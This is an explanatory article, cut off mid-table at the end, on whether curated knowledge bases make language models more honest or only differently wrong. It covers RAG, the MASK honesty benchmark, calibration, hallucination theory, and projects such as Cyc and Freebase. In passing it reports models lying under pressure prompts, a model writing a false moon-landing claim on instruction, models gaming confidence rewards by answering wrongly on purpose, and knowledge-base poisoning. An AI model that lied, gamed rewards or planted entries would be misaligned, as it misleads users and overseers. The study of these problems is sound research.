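# Whether curated knowledge bases make language models more honest or just differently wrong

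## What a curated knowledge base is and what honesty means for a model

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which text is likely to come next. Training on a very large body of writing adjusts the model's numerical parameters, and the facts it can state about the world are spread across them. Facts stored this way are hard to inspect and correct, and they are no newer than the training data. Models also produce hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements in the same fluent tone as true ones. Studies define the word differently, so a hallucination rate means little without the definition used.

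One common remedy is to connect the model to a knowledge base, a maintained collection of facts or documents in which a system can look things up. "Curated" means that people or rules decide what enters the collection and what stays. Developers hope that the model will answer from the collection and make fewer mistakes. But curators also make mistakes, leave things out, let entries go out of date and favour some subjects and viewpoints, and the model may repeat these flaws. Whether the connection makes a model more honest or only wrong about different things depends partly on how the connection works and partly on what honesty can mean for a program.

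### Entries and their keepers

Most knowledge bases store entries as statements or prose. A knowledge graph consists of statements that link two things by a relation, for example (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). A document collection has the same fact in a passage such as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867, when the city belonged to the Russian Empire, and moved to Paris in 1891 to study." A program can find everyone born in Warsaw by matching a pattern in the graph, but only because someone first defined the relation "born in". The passage keeps the context, but a reader has to interpret it to extract the fact.

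Curation is a matter of degree. The most curated collections are small ones in which a specialist checks every entry, such as a hospital's table of drug doses. Data Commons, Google's open-source repository of public statistics, is slightly less curated. *Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains that its builders spent years gathering official datasets, tracing the assumptions behind them and converting them to a common vocabulary, but the accuracy of each figure still depends on the census bureau or health agency that published it. Wikipedia and its sister graph Wikidata let almost anyone edit, under rules that other volunteers enforce. A search index of the open web is the least curated, since nobody vouches for the pages and a ranking formula does most of the selecting. Moving towards the web removes checks but usually adds coverage, the share of questions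 for which the collection contains the needed information and the system finds it.

### Three ways to connect a base to a model

The most widespread method fetches material relevant to a question and places it in the model's prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave this method its name, usually shortened to RAG. They took a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 and cut it into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A neural network turned every passage into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that a question and the passages likely to answer it receive similar lists. When a question came in, the system converted it to a vector as well and picked out the handful of passages that fitted best. A second network, the generator, then read the question together with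 each passage and assigned probabilities to possible answers. The system added these up:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y a possible answer and z a retrieved passage, and the sum runs over the retrieved passages. The retriever gives each passage the weight p(z | x), and p(y | x, z) is the probability that the generator gives the answer after reading the passage. No term represents whether the passage is true. Lewis and colleagues trained the system on pairs of questions and correct answers, which favours passages that tend to lead to correct answers but doesn't check any particular passage.

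The system did well for its time, matching the reference answer on 44.5% of Natural Questions, a test made from real search queries. A much larger closed-book model, which answers from training alone, managed 34.5%. The system's generator also used what it had learned in training. When none of the retrieved passages contained the right answer, the system still gave it in 11.8% of cases.

Lewis and colleagues also tested what happens when the collection changes. They listed 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each one, using Wikipedia indexes from 2016 and 2018. The system named about 70% of the leaders correctly when the index matched the year in question. With the 2018 index it named only 12% of the 2016 leaders, and with the 2016 index only 4% of the 2018 leaders. The experiment used a single question template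 and a generator that is tiny by present standards, but it showed that swapping the index could update the system without retraining, and that an outdated index made it name people who had left office. Lewis and colleagues cautioned that Wikipedia, or any other source, will probably never be entirely factual or free of bias.

Many later systems skip the joint training and paste the retrieved material into the prompt of a general-purpose model. The material can be data as well as prose. Radhakrishnan and colleagues fetched whole tables from Data Commons, which brought the average prompt to 38,000 tokens (word pieces) and the longest to 348,000.

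A graph or a statistical database can also be used more strictly, with software translating the question into a formal query and the database returning the value. The query for Marie Curie's birthplace is (Marie Curie, born in, ?), a statement with one part left blank. The translator that Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe splits a question into the quantity, the place and the operation, such as a ranking or a comparison. It looks up the database's identifiers for the quantity and the place, fits the pieces into one of a fixed set of templates ("How many XX in YY") and sends the result to the database. Because the figure comes from the database, no language model can have invented it, but it may still answer the wrong question. "Is California the biggest economy in the World?" requires a comparison with countries, although it doesn't name them. A translator that compared California with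 other US states would retrieve correct numbers but produce a false answer.

The knowledge base can also be used to check an answer the model has already written. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained versions of Gemma, Google's open model family, to write a short question next to every statistic in an answer, describing what the statistic measures. Their software turns that question into a query to the Data Commons database, fetches the official value and prints it beside the model's own figure, with its source. Readers see both numbers and have to choose between them. A claim goes unchecked if the model attaches no question to it, or if Data Commons has no matching figure.

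None of these arrangements checks whether the entry itself is correct. If Data Commons holds a wrong unemployment rate, prompt retrieval feeds it to the model, a formal query returns it unchanged, and a draft check prints it as the official value even when the model's own figure was right.

### Truthful, honest and faithful

An answer is truthful if it matches the facts. It is faithful if it matches the retrieved material, even if that material is wrong. A model is honest if it asserts only what it believes and does not hide its uncertainty.

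Suppose that the knowledge base contains a false entry, (Marie Curie, born in, Kraków), and that a user asks where she was born. The entry might be a slip, or it might be a case of poisoning, in which someone places false or manipulative material where a model will learn or retrieve it. If the model learned in training that the answer is Warsaw, it faces a knowledge conflict: the retrieved material contradicts its training. (The term also covers retrieved passages that contradict one another.) Four outcomes are possible, among others:

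| What the model holds to be true | What it answers | Truthful | Honest | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraków | "She was born in Kraków." | No | Yes | Yes |
| Warsaw | "She was born in Kraków." | No | No | Yes |
| Warsaw | "She was born in Warsaw." | Yes | Yes | No |
| Warsaw | "The database gives Kraków, but that appears to be an error for Warsaw." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The top two rows contain the same sentence, so a test that compares answers with the facts marks both as wrong, and a test that compares them with the retrieved text marks both as right. Telling the sincere mistake from the lie requires knowing what the model believes. An accurate answer can also be dishonest if the model doesn't believe it, as *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a project preview from June 2026, points out. This would happen if a model believed the answer was Kraków but copied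 a correct entry without accepting it.

The bottom row depends on the difference between reporting an entry and asserting its content. "The database gives Kraków as her birthplace" is true as long as the entry exists, while "She was born in Kraków" is true only if she was. Attribution therefore lets a model pass on a doubtful entry without asserting it, and tells the reader where to check. But if the model holds Warsaw to be true and replies only that the database gives Kraków, the reply is accurate and still misleads the reader. Honesty also rules out hiding uncertainty, so the bare attribution is not honest in that case.

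### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

A test of honesty has to establish what a model holds to be true before it can detect statements that contradict it. Many tests that developers have presented as honesty tests skip this step and compare answers with the facts, so a more knowledgeable model looks more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) sets out to separate honesty from knowledge. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree. This working definition leaves open whether a model believes anything in the human sense.

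Each of the benchmark's 1,500 items is about a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. People wrote a pressure prompt for each item that gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement or a grant proposal. To establish its belief, the model separately gets the same question in neutral form three times, plus two indirect questions if the proposition is yes-or-no. Another language model identifies which version of the proposition each reply commits to. A program then counts the item as a lie if the statement under pressure differs from the belief, and as inaccurate if the belief differs from the facts. Evasive replies and items on which the model has no stable belief do not count as lies.

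Ren and colleagues ran the test on 30 models. Among the ten best-known, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while the honesty score fell (−0.60). The fall should be interpreted cautiously because the honesty score is the share of items without a lie, so ignorance can raise it. The very small Llama 3.2 1B scored better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it lied on only 13.1% of items, but it was openly honest on just 13.9%, compared with Claude's 47.6%. On most of the rest, it was evasive or had no stable belief. The negative correlation weakened when Ren and colleagues excluded items without a stable belief, and disappeared under a stricter rule that counted any lie in ten attempts. It is safer to conclude that greater knowledge brought no gain in honesty, and perhaps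 no loss.

MASK's measurements contain some error. On a sample of 150 items, its automatic pipeline agreed with hand-assigned labels 86.4% of the time. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) found that models often lie about something other than the proposition being tested, and that the benchmark then labels these responses honest. According to the paper, this is less of a problem when the aim is to compare models with one another. MASK also ignores lies of omission, so a model that said only "the database gives Kraków" would pass.

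Scores have changed a lot since 2025. The best models on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard now avoid lying on about 96% of items. In the preview of the replication, two of seven newer models combined high accuracy with high honesty, and most of the others stayed on or below the old downward trend. Scores can also fall from one version to the next. Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial digest of Anthropic's results, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a lower rate for the newer model. Mythos 5.1 would write that the moon landing was fake when instructed to in a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). Its visible reasoning described the claim as false and the request as low in harm.

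Honesty can also improve without new facts. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that altering Llama 3.3 70B's internal activity while it generated text raised its MASK score from 53.6% to 81.2%. If training on more data raises accuracy without raising honesty, and an adjustment that adds no information raises honesty, there is little reason to expect that supplying facts will be enough to make a model honest.

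In 27% of the items in Scale Labs' private MASK set, the system prompt privately gives the model the relevant facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. These items come close to the situation of a model with a knowledge base. Models lied on them too, and Ren and colleagues found that no type of scenario accounted for a disproportionate share of the lies. This shows that a model can make false statements even with the right facts in its prompt. But an ordinary lookup system doesn't pressure the model to mislead the user, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in normal use.

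These items also treat the supplied facts as the model's belief without checking, an assumption that can fail with a real knowledge base. If the prompt contained a false entry, a model that repeated Kraków would be scored as honest even if it believed Warsaw was correct. Elsewhere in the benchmark, Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that offer "new evidence" because they might change the belief being measured. A retrieved passage is also new evidence. An honesty test for models connected to a knowledge base would have to ask for the belief both with and without the passage, then compare both replies with the answer the user gets.

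### Scoring answers, abstentions and confidence

Lying is a blatant form of dishonesty, but a more common one is stating a guess as if it were known. Whether a test detects this depends on how it treats abstention, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know".

Take two systems and 100 questions. System A answers everything, and system B declines when it is unsure.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Right minus wrong |
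|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 40 |
| System B | 60 | 10 | 30 | 60% | 50 |

System A, with 70 right answers and 30 wrong, beats system B, with 60 right and 10 wrong, on accuracy, which doesn't penalise wrong guesses. If each error loses half a point, they tie at 55 (70 − 30 × 0.5 and 60 − 10 × 0.5), and B leads under any larger penalty. Which system is better therefore depends on how much a wrong answer harms the person relying on it. In a pharmacy, the appropriate penalty is far more than half a point, which favours B.

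Real models differ in the same way. AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, scores models by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, with abstentions counting as zero. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. *Behold Mythos!* reported that a related model, Claude Fable 5, came first in factual recall on the same test and 15th on a measure of how often a model declines instead of answering wrongly. In the table, that measure would cover the 30 questions A didn't get right, all of which it answered wrongly, and the 40 B didn't get right, of which it answered 10 wrongly and declined 30.

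Abstention is all or nothing. A model can also attach a degree of confidence to each answer, and calibration is the match between that confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a well-calibrated model gives 90% confidence to a large batch of answers, about nine in ten of them are correct. The usual yardstick is the expected calibration error. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, compute it by sorting answers into ten bins according to stated confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

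ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It states 90% confidence in 60 of them and gets 48 right, or 80%, so the gap is 0.10. It states 60% confidence in the other 40 and gets 24 right, or 60%, so the gap is zero. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives an error of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. This is better than the averages above 0.4 that Liu and colleagues measured in small open models with retrieved passages.

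A low calibration error does not guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. The model in the example got 72 answers right. If it had stated 72% confidence for every answer, its calibration error would have been zero, but users could not have relied on its confidence to tell which answers to trust. Liu and colleagues therefore also report the probability that a right answer carries higher confidence than a wrong one. With ties counted as half, the model in the example scores 0.62, while a model that always states 72% scores 0.5, the same as chance.

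### Two hypotheses

According to the more-honest hypothesis, a curated base gives a model something to check its answers against, so it can tell supported answers from unsupported ones. If so, false answers should become rarer, even counting errors that come from the base. Stated confidence should be high where a sound entry exists and low where none does, which would reduce calibration error. The model should abstain mostly on questions the base does not cover. When an entry conflicts with what the model learned in training, the answer should attribute the claim to the entry or mention the conflict.

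The differently-wrong hypothesis is that the model's answers follow the base whether or not the base is right. If so, errors should cluster around false, outdated, missing and slanted entries, and should change when someone swaps one base for another, as the leaders' names did in the experiment by Lewis and colleagues. The model's confidence should stay the same or rise whenever it has retrieved text, even if the text is irrelevant. An attacker should be able to change an answer by planting an entry.

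A rise in average accuracy is consistent with both hypotheses, because most entries in a well-kept base are correct and a model that merely copies them will do well. The hypotheses differ on questions where the base is wrong or has no answer. A more honest model would express lower confidence, attribute its answer to a source, or say "I don't know", while a model that is just differently wrong would answer as confidently as it does on any other question.

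## Theory: which errors a knowledge base can remove

A model invents a birthday when it lacks the right date and answers anyway. A knowledge base can supply the date, but it doesn't stop the model from guessing when the base has no date either. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traced the missing fact to the first stage of training and the guess to the way developers grade models. A revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), added an experiment on four commercial models.

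### Facts that training leaves out

Kalai and colleagues assume that the text used in pretraining, the first stage, contains no false statements and prove that the model will produce some all the same. Their proof compares writing with an easier task, sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and from the same source as the training text, the other half plausible falsehoods chosen at random. A language model can sort the pile by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above a fixed cut-off. For any such model,

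error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false responses. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's own output that clears the cut-off and the share of real text that does. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

If someone's birthday never appears in the training text, nothing distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so the sorting error is large. The only valid responses are the right date and "I don't know", so |V| ÷ |E| is about 0.005. The model will therefore often write a false date.

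To estimate how common such gaps are, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a training text gives people's birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are about people whose birthday is given only once. If so many people turn up just once, many others have probably been missed. Turing's method uses that share, 20%, as an estimate of the chance that the next birthday belongs to someone new. A pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get a national capital wrong, because capitals appear over and over. A knowledge base is well suited to removing errors about rare facts, since looking up a date works equally well whether the training text contained it a thousand times or never.

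Repetition doesn't always prevent errors, though. Models often invent references, even though the titles of books and articles usually appear on many web pages. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this may be because neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. Guo and Li (2026) offer a reason in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*. They consider a model that has seen every true fact and only has to recognise the facts later, using limited memory. They prove that, under the usual training objective, the model makes the best use of that memory by accepting all the facts and some falsehoods with the same high confidence. Forgetting a few facts, or being slightly unsure of everything, would be less efficient.

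Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, calculate a minimum rate for these false acceptances when true statements are rare among plausible ones. A model that recognises every fact but has kept only 7 bits about each must accept at least one in every 128 (2⁷) falsehoods. A stricter cut-off would reduce false acceptances, but the model would then also reject some facts.

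Guo and Li note that external storage lifts the memory limit. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) make the same case with a different argument in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*. The conference version, *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*, proves that a model's parameter count limits how many facts it can memorise, while a model that looks facts up has no such limit. These results give good reason to expect fewer errors of memory, but they don't cover what happens when the external store is wrong or has no answer.

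### Why guessing pays

Later stages of training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that grading discourages this. Most tests score accuracy alone, so a model that is right with probability p earns p points on average by answering and zero by declining, and even a wild guess raises its expected score. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. For example, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

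Their remedy is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. The expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Adding pt to both sides gives p > t, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. For t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 3 points, which the 2025 preprint misprints as 2. At 80% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, and at 70% it is −0.2. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points.

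In the *Nature* experiment, Kalai and colleagues had each model answer SimpleQA questions twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this precaution lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer optimizing for accuracy would have dropped it. When the question stated a penalty of one point per error, the precaution raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the precaution, which is worse than if they had never answered.

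Kalai and colleagues point out that their result on guessing holds for any language model, including one with RAG. If the search finds nothing convincing, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess. Some answers can't be found, such as a birthday that nobody has published. Retrieval also may not help with other errors, such as miscounting the letters in a word.

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, applied the threshold rule to three commercial RAG products, one of them sold by their company, CustomGPT.ai. Each product received the same 1,000 documents and 1,000 questions, 18 of which the documents could not answer. Wrong answers lost 4 points, which corresponds to a threshold of 80%, but the products were not told this. The wrong-answer rate was about 56% for a model without retrieval and 2–3% for the products. On the 18 unanswerable questions, each asked three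 times, OpenAI's product answered in 22% of trials, CustomGPT.ai's in 17% and Google's in 98%, even though Google's had instructions to decline. Eighteen questions are too few to rank the products precisely, but chance is unlikely to explain why Google's product guessed almost every time the documents had no answer.

The theory doesn't establish how much of the problem comes from missing facts and how much from the reward for guessing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't separate them empirically. Their relative contributions matter because a knowledge base can supply missing facts but doesn't change the reward for guessing.

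Changing the reward is also harder than the threshold rule suggests. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), an earlier attempt to train models on stated thresholds did not make them behave differently at different thresholds. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models learned to collect some rewards for accurate confidence by answering wrongly on purpose, mostly by abstaining, which the experiment counted as wrong.

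### Adding up the errors

Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never hallucinate: a database of questions and answers, plus a calculator, that replies "I don't know" to everything else. For this to work, the stored answers have to be right, the system has to use them correctly, and it has to decline whenever it finds nothing. A simple formula adds up what happens when a real system falls short:

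share of wrong answers = c[e + (1 − e)m] + (1 − c)g

In the formula, c is the share of questions the knowledge base covers, and e is the share of retrieved entries that are wrong. The model misuses a correct entry at rate m, for instance by misreading it. On questions the base doesn't cover, the model guesses wrong at rate g. The formula assumes that a wrong entry always produces a wrong answer.

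As an illustration with invented values, let c = 0.7, e = 0.03 and m = 0.05, and compare two guessing rates.

| Errors per 1,000 questions | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entry, copied | 21 | 21 |
| Right entry, misused | 34 | 34 |
| No entry, wrong guess | 90 | 180 |
| Total | 145 (14.5%) | 235 (23.5%) |

A closed-book model that is wrong 20% of the time makes 200 errors on 1,000 questions. The system with the knowledge base does better than this in the first case and worse in the second, with the same base in both. The system and the closed-book model break even at a guessing rate of about 0.48.

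The guessing rate can be higher than the closed-book average because the questions a base doesn't cover may be about obscure subjects, which the model also remembers poorly. If the closed-book model is wrong on 30% of the uncovered questions, it must be wrong on about 16% of the covered ones to average 20% overall. In the first case, then, the base halves the error rate on covered questions, to about 8%, and leaves the rate on uncovered ones unchanged. In the second case, the model guesses wrongly on uncovered questions twice as often as it would have without the base, perhaps because irrelevant passages mislead it. In the test by Do Rosario and colleagues, between 6% and 37% of trials on unanswerable questions ended in a wrong answer, depending on the product.

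Even in the favourable case, the base makes the model differently wrong to some extent, because some of the errors are new. If the base's mistakes are unrelated to the model's own, the model would have correctly answered from memory about 18 of the 21 questions whose entries are wrong. But correcting every entry would prevent only 20 errors per 1,000 questions, while declining to answer every question the base doesn't cover would prevent 90 or 180.

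Declining leaves 300 questions unanswered. The system would then give 645 right answers and 55 wrong ones, compared with 800 and 200 for a closed-book model that answers everything. By the scoring rule above, the two tie when the penalty for an error is about 1.07 points, which corresponds to a threshold of 52%. If the penalty is larger, the system that declines scores higher.

The formula can't show which case a real product resembles without measurements of all four quantities on the questions people actually ask. Even if a base has few wrong entries, they can be the ones people look up most. The quantities may also change together. For example, adding entries quickly raises coverage, but it may also raise the error rate if curators check the new entries less carefully. Similarly, the threshold rule in the theorems describes the best policy for a model that maximises its score, but a trained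 model may follow some other policy.

### Errors that many people share

Two systems with the same error rate can do different kinds of damage. Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question, each using a different model, and every model has an independent 3% chance of being wrong. About 30 people get a wrong answer, and anyone who asks two more models will almost certainly discover the mistake. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.03³, or about 1 in 37,000. Now suppose all the models copy one entry, which has a 3% chance of being wrong. The average is still 30 wrong answers, but either nobody gets one or all 1,000 people do, and asking another model can't reveal the mistake because it gives the same answer.

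Closed-book models also tend to share errors, so the real contrast is smaller. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The typical figure among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong.

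The Colombian study concludes that reliability has to come from better models or from grounding answers in sources, since consensus doesn't provide it. Grounding would help with the misconceptions the models share. But if every model uses the same legal database, a mistake in it reaches all of them, including models that would have disagreed. The precaution in the *Nature* experiment would also miss the mistake, because a model that reads the same wrong entry twice will probably give the same wrong answer twice. But a database mistake is easier to repair, because correcting one entry fixes the answer for everyone who uses the database, while a misconception in the parameters of 15 models has to be trained out of each one.

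### How far to trust an entry

In the illustration, an answer based on an entry is right with probability 0.97 × 0.95, or about 92%. A model that gives 99% confidence whenever it finds an entry is overconfident by about 7 percentage points. To correct this, it needs an estimate of how often the knowledge base is wrong. Reading the entry more carefully won't help, because a false entry can be as clear as a true one.

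A single estimate of the whole knowledge base's accuracy would be enough to make the model calibrated on average. To tell good entries from bad ones, the model also needs information about each entry, such as its age, its source or the track record of whoever added it.

The model's own memory is another clue, and how much weight it deserves depends on how reliable the base is. Suppose the base gives Kraków as Marie Curie's birthplace and the model remembers Warsaw. Suppose also that the base is right about such facts 97% of the time and the model 95%, with independent errors. When the two disagree, the entry is right in about 62% of cases, since 0.97 × 0.05 is larger than 0.03 × 0.95. The model should therefore favour the entry, but with much less confidence than usual. If the base is right only 90% of the time, the entry is right in just 31% of disagreements, and the model should trust its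 memory instead.

*ERA* (2026), a method for making RAG systems more honest, builds on this idea by measuring the conflict between a model's own knowledge and the retrieved evidence. It treats the two sources as independent, as the example does, which is a strong assumption when a model may have learned its facts from an older copy of the same encyclopedia. If Kraków was already in that copy, the model would answer Kraków too, and the agreement would make it more confident in a wrong answer.

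## Project histories: Cyc, Freebase, Wikidata and Data Commons

Curators' work affects both the share of questions a knowledge base covers and the share of its entries that are wrong. Four large projects have organised this work differently. Cyc employs specialists who write rules by hand. Freebase, which was owned by a company, combined volunteer editing with bulk imports. Wikidata relies on volunteers and a non-profit foundation, and Data Commons relies on engineers who convert official statistics. All four began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and only Freebase has closed.

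### Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give computers the everyday knowledge that writers take for granted. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples such as "You have to be awake to eat." Books rarely state such facts because readers would find them insulting. But a program that lacks this knowledge misreads ordinary text, so it can't acquire the knowledge by reading. Lenat planned to solve this problem by writing about a million rules by hand. He expected Cyc to then gather more knowledge by reading, beginning in the mid-1990s.

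By 1995, Cyc had taken a person-century of work. Its staff had written about a million rules, using a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 concepts, and the system had inferred and stored millions more.

In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) describe how Cyc's staff took random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. If someone leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", the head must be the horse's, since horses have heads and barns don't. A specialist noted down each piece of knowledge like this and generalised it as far as it would go. For example, "Different horses don't share a leg" became "different physical objects don't share physical parts". The specialist then wrote the rule in formal logic and chose the contexts in which it held. A software tool pointed out any older rule that seemed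 to contradict the new one. Often both were right, but at different times or in different settings, so each went into its own context. Cyc can therefore name several Jedi in the context of *Star Wars* and answer that the real world has none.

Almost every rule in Cyc is a default that allows exceptions. At first, each rule carried a number for its certainty. Lenat dropped the numbers because nobody knew the real probabilities, and dozens of people were inventing decimals for hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc now collects arguments for and against each possible answer and applies further rules to choose between them.

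Lenat and Marcus give the example of Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. If most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most people in Vitoria speak Basque, Cyc prefers the more specific rule and concludes that Fred speaks Basque. It can list every rule behind the conclusion and where each came from. In the real Vitoria, most people speak Spanish at home. If a curator had entered the example as fact, Cyc would have given a full explanation for an answer that is probably wrong. A reader could use the explanation to find the bad rule, but not to estimate how often Cyc's rules are wrong, and that rate is needed to set a model's confidence in them.

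Yuxi Liu's *Cyc*, a critical history from 2025 written as an obituary, puts the project's eventual size at 30 million rules, its cost at $200 million, or nearly $7 a rule, and the labour at 2,000 person-years. Lenat, Cyc's founder, and Marcus give the same figure for labour. Staff produced about 10,000 rules per person-year up to 1995 and about 15,000 afterwards. The comparison is rough, and Lenat considered the exact number of rules a misleading measure, because one general rule about professions can replace a million specific ones such as "surgeons are rarely masons". Still, output per person rose by only about half, and it should have risen far more if Cyc had begun to learn by reading.

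In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* described Lucid, a company that was bringing Cyc to market. One of its projects helped the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" and was supposed to receive a list of patients with the reasoning for each choice. Cycorp, which owns Cyc, markets it for hospital operations and supply chains. In 2017, Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc, a free version containing part of the knowledge base. Lenat died in 2023.

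Liu concludes that Cyc failed and may never reach intellectual maturity, and that Cycorp's secrecy made matters worse. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who later wrote the 2023 paper with Lenat, complained in 2015 with the computer scientist Ernest Davis that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. Liu judges Cyc against Lenat's own goal of general intelligence. A knowledge base could fall far short of that goal and still be good at catching a language model's mistakes, but outsiders have had little chance to test whether Cyc can do this.

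### The proposal to join Cyc to a language model

Lenat and Marcus argue that language models need a knowledge base like Cyc because their training makes them plausible rather than correct. The training text also leaves out what everyone already knows. Searching the web for whether people believe that cats can breathe returns millions of pages on related questions, but none on that one. When Lenat and Marcus asked ChatGPT in 2023 whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe, it answered incorrectly.

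Doug Lenat and Gary Marcus consider a knowledge graph too simple because a list of links between pairs of things can't state general rules. "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother" have the same grammar, but all Swedes share one king and not one mother. Formal logic can express the difference by stating whether one person fits every Swede or each Swede has their own. Reasoning with this richer logic is slower. Cyc has more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs, each quick at one kind of problem, plus a general one that in principle could handle anything. Lenat's team switched the general one off after it ran out of time on over a million queries in a row.

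Lenat and Marcus propose using Cyc and a language model to challenge each other's claims. A claim from the model would be suspect if no logical argument supported it, and a deduction from Cyc would be suspect if it resembled nothing people have written. Cyc could also derive new consequences from a conversation and pass them to the model, generate billions of common-sense statements as training text, or remove false statements from the text before training. Lenat and Marcus don't discuss the risk that, if Cyc misclassified a true statement as false, the filter would delete it and the error would end up in the model's parameters.

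Language models could also help Cyc by drafting new rules for it. Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3 to translate an English question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain day. The result looked right at first glance, but GPT-3 had made the date, rather than the person, the thing that touched the object. Lenat and Marcus still thought Cyc might be able to repair such drafts more easily than it could translate English unaided.

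The paper's best example concerns explanation and comes from a project with the Cleveland Clinic. Researchers had found many statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases, most of them noise. Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each link, such as a mutation that affects a gene, which alters a protein, which eventually weakens bone. A chain often implied something else that the researchers could check in the patient records, such as slightly raised vitamin D, so the data could expose a mistaken rule. But the project involved no language model, and the paper reports no test of a combined system.

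The argument from common sense has weakened since 2023, because newer models have learned much of this knowledge from text and further training, without Cyc. The argument about sources has held up better, because a closed-book model still can't list the documents an answer is based on. But Cyc would give only part of that list from its own contents, because nearly all its entries are general rules. It looks up most particular facts on the internet or in outside databases, so an answer checked by Cyc would still depend on other curators.

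### Freebase and the loss of an owner

Freebase held particular facts of the kind that Cyc mostly omits. The company Metaweb opened it to the public in 2007 as a "Wikipedia for structured data", and Google bought Metaweb in 2010. Volunteers and Google staff maintained Freebase, with large imports from sources such as Wikipedia and the music database MusicBrainz. It became the open core of the Knowledge Graph, the database Google uses in its search engine. Google did not disclose the purchase price, so there is no cost figure for Freebase to compare with Cyc's.

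In 2014 Google announced that it would close Freebase and help move its contents to Wikidata, which it considered better suited to lead an open project. Freebase stopped accepting edits on March 31, 2015. Pellissier Tanon, Vrandečić and colleagues (2016), in *From Freebase to Wikidata*, describe the move. Four of the five worked at Google and the fifth at Wikimedia Deutschland, the German association that develops Wikidata's software, so this is an inside account. It records how little got across in the first year:

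| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Facts in the last full copy of Freebase | 3 billion |
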